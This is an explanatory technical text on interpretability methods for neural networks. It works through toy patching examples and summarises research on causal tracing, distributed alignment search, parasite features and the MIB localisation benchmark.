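In the three-unit layer, h₁ is an unrelated bit K, h₂ is K xor the task variable T, and the network outputs h₁ xor h₂, which equals T. In a clean run with T = 1 and K = 0, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and the output is 1. The table shows the output after patching from three different donors.

| Donor input | h₁ and h₂ in the donor | Patch h₁ | Patch h₂ | Patch both |
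|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0, K = 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T = 0, K = 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, K = 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the first donor, patching h₁ flips the output and patching h₂ does nothing. With the second, the reverse is true. Patching can reveal a unit only if its activation differs between the two runs, and with each donor only one unit's activation differs.

The third donor has the same label as the clean run, yet patching either unit alone changes the answer. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the patched unit carried the donor's label. The patch may only have broken the match between the two units.

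Researchers usually prefer pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible besides the task variable. Here, such pairs would keep K fixed, and researchers would attribute the whole effect to h₂. If T is parity and K is the slant of the handwriting, the experiment would support the claim that a change in parity reaches the output through h₂ when the slant stays the same, but not the claim that only h₂ carries parity and h₁ does not.

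Averaging over donors solves only part of this problem. Over random donors with the opposite label, h₁ and h₂ each have an average effect of 0.5, so they get equal credit. But two units that each supplied half of the logit difference would have the same average, with an effect of 0.5 for every donor. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to look at the individual effects as well as the average, and patch both units at once.

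Averaging the donors' activations before patching can destroy the information about T. h₁ and h₂ each average 0.5 whether T is 0 or 1, so the averaged donor is the same for both labels.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, that the choice of donor input largely defines the task. In their multiple-choice questions, a good donor can distinguish whether a swap copies the answer's position or its letter. Suppose the target question labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while in the donor the second is correct. If the donor also uses A to D, copying either the position or the letter would produce "B". If the donor uses P to S, copying the position would still produce "B", but copying the letter would produce "Q".

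### From gender bias to stored facts

In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues examined gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying how an effect passes through intermediate variables. A typical prompt was "The nurse said that", and they measured how probable "he" was relative to "she" as the next word. The total effect is how much this relative probability changes when "man" replaces "nurse". To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value for "man". To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". They did the same for attention heads and found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the effect.

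Direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect if contributions are additive, but not in general. In the first two-copy network, changing the label from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. Changing only one copy also changes the output by 1, and so does changing everything except that copy, so the two effects add up to 2. In the second network, both effects are 0.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a restoration procedure they called causal tracing to look for facts in GPT models. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors representing the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle". They then restored one internal activation at a time. Restoring activations of feedforward layers in the middle of the network often had a large effect at the subject's last token, and Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store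 facts. They also developed ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such layer, and its success seemed to support the proposal.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, as it should if tracing shows where a model stores the fact. They found almost no relationship between tracing effects and editing success. Knowing which layer was edited predicted success well, and adding the fact's tracing effect at that layer improved the prediction very little. Edits could succeed even in layers where tracing gave no sign that the fact was stored.

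The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Suppose a network computes a bit in its first layer, and the next two layers copy it to the output. Restoring the activation at any of the three layers restores the answer, although only the first layer's weights compute the bit. Editing any of the layers can also change the answer. For example, an edit could make the last layer reverse the bit, but this would not show that the last layer had stored anything.

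*Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes where a signal takes effect from which parameters produce it. It compares a base model with a specialised version of it on a fixed input. Patching activations from the specialised model into the base model shows where the signal takes effect, but the paper uses only weight patching to attribute the signal to particular parameters.

### When one position is not enough

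A language model can infer a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (May 2026), Cheng and Zhang asked which activations convey the task. They gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five examples of one of eight tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, repeating it or giving its antonym, followed by a new input.

At the last token of the fifth example, probes identified the task with 100% accuracy in all three layers reported. Cheng and Zhang then replaced the activation at that token with one from prompts for another task. They counted a transfer when the model performed that other task on the new input. There were no transfers at any of the 28 layers, and none when they patched the first token of the new input instead.

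The activation at the last example evidently contained the information, but setting that activation to zero in layer 14 left accuracy at 100%. A likely explanation is that the other four examples still show the original task.

Swapping many positions at once did work for some tasks. The best-studied pair used capitals as the donor task and repetition as the target task, with 50 trials in layer 8:

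| Activations replaced | Transfer |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the examples | 96% |
| Output tokens of the examples | 94% |
| Input tokens of the examples | 0% |

This pair is far from typical. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the output tokens for all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, average transfer was 16.7%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and 40 stayed below 10%.

Replacing every example's activations in an early layer also comes close to replacing the examples in the prompt, so success there does little to show where the task information is held. Swapping activations at the output tokens alone was nearly sufficient, and transfer fell almost to zero by layer 16, presumably because later tokens had by then received what they needed from the examples. These two results are more informative. Cheng and Zhang place the best layer at about 30% of the network's depth, but layer 8 was the earliest of the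 four layers they list for these swaps in the main model.

Cheng and Zhang's claim that patching a single position fails also goes further than their evidence. They tested two positions, and neither was the prompt's final token, from which the model produces its answer. In 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues transferred tasks by patching the final token, even when the prompt's examples showed a different task. Cheng and Zhang also averaged their donor activations over ten prompts, which could remove information carried by combinations of units, as it would for h₁ and h₂.

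The successful swaps may have transferred the form of the answer more than the task. Capitals and capitals followed by a full stop are the same operation, but swaps between them produced no transfer, while swaps between repeating a word with and without a comma gave 90%. Similarly, the probes may have recognised the kind of token that ends an example. The paper's text reports no transfer after shuffling the positions of the donor activations, but its table of controls gives 55% for the capitals and repetition pair, against 95% for the unshuffled donor.

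In other recent studies, patching recovered only part of an effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched two groups of tokens that seemed important for how a change in the prompt altered a model's response. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, patching the tokens of the question recovered 11.3% of the change in the output probabilities, and patching both groups recovered 19.3%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) patched one layer at a time to study function vectors, which are vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Mean recovery was 0.275 to 0.295 in the Llama models and 0.101 in an instruction-tuned Gemma model, even though Gemma was better at the tasks. The paper suggests that Gemma spreads the effect over more layers. Low recovery at every single layer fits that explanation, but it could also have other causes, such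 as later layers compensating for the patch.

### Swapping along a learned direction

A task variable may correspond to a combination of units, so that swapping any single unit also changes other variables. Suppose g₁ = T + N and g₂ = T − N, where T is the task variable and N is unrelated to the task, and the output is 1 when g₁ + g₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. On the target input, T is −1 and N is 2, so the units are (1, −3) and the output is 0. On the donor input, T is 1 and N is −1, so the units are (0, 2) and the output is 1. Copying g₁ from the donor to the target leaves the output at 0. Copying g₂ instead changes the output to 1, but also changes N from 2 to −0.5.

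We can instead swap only the component of the activations along a chosen direction. For a vector v of length 1, the patched activations are

h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h) v.

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the units become (3, −1). T is now 1, as in the donor, and N is still 2, as in the target.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such directions. The experimenter first writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, with an intermediate variable such as the carried 1 in addition. For each pair of inputs, the experimenter works out what the algorithm would output if this variable took its value from the donor input and everything else stayed the same. Training then adjusts the directions, with the network's weights frozen, so that swapping activations along them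 produces that output as often as possible. The success rate on held-out pairs is called interchange intervention accuracy.

DAS could find a direction in the three-unit layer that works for every donor. If we copy the difference h₁ − h₂ from the donor and leave the sum h₁ + h₂ unchanged, the output always matches the donor's label, because the earlier formula, ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁), equals |h₁ − h₂|. In the clean run above, copying the difference from either donor with T = 0 sets both units to 0.5.

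However, no real image gives these units a value of 0.5, and the result depends on how the network computes the xor. The formula ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2 ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) gives the same output on every real image but depends only on the sum. In a network that used this formula, copying the difference would have no effect, and copying the sum would always transfer the label. As with single units, the recorded activations and outputs do not determine which direction the network uses.

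### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that a learned direction can pass this test by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose that a label is −1 or 1 and a layer has three units:

- x equals the label, and the network uses it.
- c also equals the label, but no later unit reads it.
- d is 0 on every real input, although later units would respond to it.

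The output is the sign of x + 2d. Swapping c alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping d alone has no effect because d is always 0. Swapping along the direction halfway between c and d can change the output. If the target label is −1 and the donor label is 1, the swap adds 1 to both units, so d becomes 1 and the output is the sign of −1 + 2, which is the donor's label. The swap also works with the labels reversed, so interchange accuracy is 100%, although neither c nor d normally affects the output.

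Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a component that later layers ignore is not a fault in itself. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that a genuine representation need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. In the example, the label varies along x and c together. Swapping along the direction halfway between them transfers the label because of x, and including c does no harm.

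One way to distinguish the two cases is to remove c, the ignored part of the direction, and repeat the swap. The genuine direction is then x alone, which still transfers the label, and the misleading one is d alone, which has no effect. This check is less useful if the network uses c for some other purpose.

Sutter and colleagues describe that broader problem using the term "parasite feature", which joins a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that changes the output. They trained swaps in the language model Pythia-1B to make the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. English has no such rule, and every subject was singular, but the learned swaps still gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb's number.

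Their swaps rotated the activations, as standard DAS does, and then applied an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. This slightly more flexible map can amplify a weak connection. For example, if it replaces the coordinates c and d with c and d − 10c, swapping c while holding d − 10c fixed changes d by ten times the change in c. Rotations alone had some effect in these experiments but did not reliably link the features. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter assumptions, rotations can also produce parasite features.

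A second experiment tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping two dimensions found with the more flexible map changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. Removing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs those two dimensions for addition, although Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might compensate.

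They also plotted which answer the model gives at each point in the two dimensions. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. For the two parasite features, the prompts differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. Interchange accuracy alone would not reveal this difference, so such a plot is worth making whenever a swap succeeds.

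### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, does not require the map from activations to variables to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations and that the layer's activations can produce every possible output.

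A flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, so a swap can succeed even if the network never computed the hypothesised variable. Because the activations identify the input, the map can translate them into the variable's value and a code for everything else about the input. After a swap, the value and the code together determine what the algorithm should output. The inverse map then only has to translate them into an activation that makes the network give this output.

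Experiments confirmed this, including on indirect object identification, a task in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on this task in language models with random weights, and they also succeeded in small trained models that could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map needed still gives some information about the network.

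Restricting the map to rotations avoids this result but could miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. Choosing a family of maps is like choosing a family of probes, and similar precautions apply. Researchers can state the family in advance and also test it on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as well, the accuracy is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

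### How the localisation methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests localisation methods on common tasks, models and donor inputs. One of its two tracks concerns circuits, meaning sets of components, such as attention heads and feedforward layers, and the connections between them. A method scores every connection, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and patches the rest from a donor input. If m is the difference between the logits of the target's and the donor's correct answers, the faithfulness of a circuit is

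(m of the circuit − m with everything patched) / (m of the full model − m with everything patched).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of different sizes and averages its distance from 1, so lower scores are better.

Measuring the exact effect of patching each connection takes a separate run. Attribution patching approximates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between donor and target activations by the gradient of m. This can fail if m is not linear in the activations. Suppose m is ReLU(t − 1), and an activation t is 0 on the target and 2 on the donor. Patching raises m from 0 to 1, but the gradient at t = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values. The average here is about 0.5, and multiplying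 it by the difference of 2 gives about 1, the correct effect.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that added new methods to the benchmark in November 2025. The table combines some of the competition's results with the original benchmark results.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
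|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of four methods (2025 entry) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
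| Filtering out unstable connections (2025 entry) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Mueller and colleagues judged integrated gradients over inputs to be the best of the original methods overall. The new entries matched or slightly beat the strongest earlier scores in these three columns, but Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the measure.

Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it is slow. It also patches one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. But attribution methods share this limitation, so it cannot fully explain the gap.

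Most of these scores measure whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, since nobody knows the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to use a particular circuit for the indirect object task, so they knew its true circuit. Integrated gradients over activations identified the true connections with an AUROC of 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. This is only one artificial model, but it shows that a method can score well on faithfulness in GPT-2 and still do badly at finding a known mechanism.

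The benchmark's other track tests whether swaps can change a specific variable. The table gives interchange accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The variables are the continent of a city, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the carried 1 in addition.

| What the swap replaces | Continent | Position | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
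| All activations in the layer at one token | 53% (62%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64% (72%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Selected units | 68% (80%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Directions from DAS | 75% (83%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| DAS with an added tanh function (2025 entry) | 84% (89%) | – | 53% (65%) |
| DAS with an added nonlinear network (2025 entry) | 83% (89%) | 81% (94%) | – |

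Replacing all the activations does poorly because it also changes variables that should stay the same. Choosing individual units works better, and for these variables it also outperforms choosing sparse autoencoder features. Learned directions score even higher, but DAS has an advantage because it uses the hypothesised algorithm to construct its directions, while the other original methods only select from existing features.

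The nonlinear entries clearly outperformed DAS for the continent. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn a variable instead of finding one in the model, and ask for more controls. For example, Mueller and colleagues suggest that the low scores for the carried 1 may mean either that Llama has no such variable or that it encodes the variable nonlinearly. A more flexible map could raise the score in either case, as the parasite feature for the same variable and model shows.
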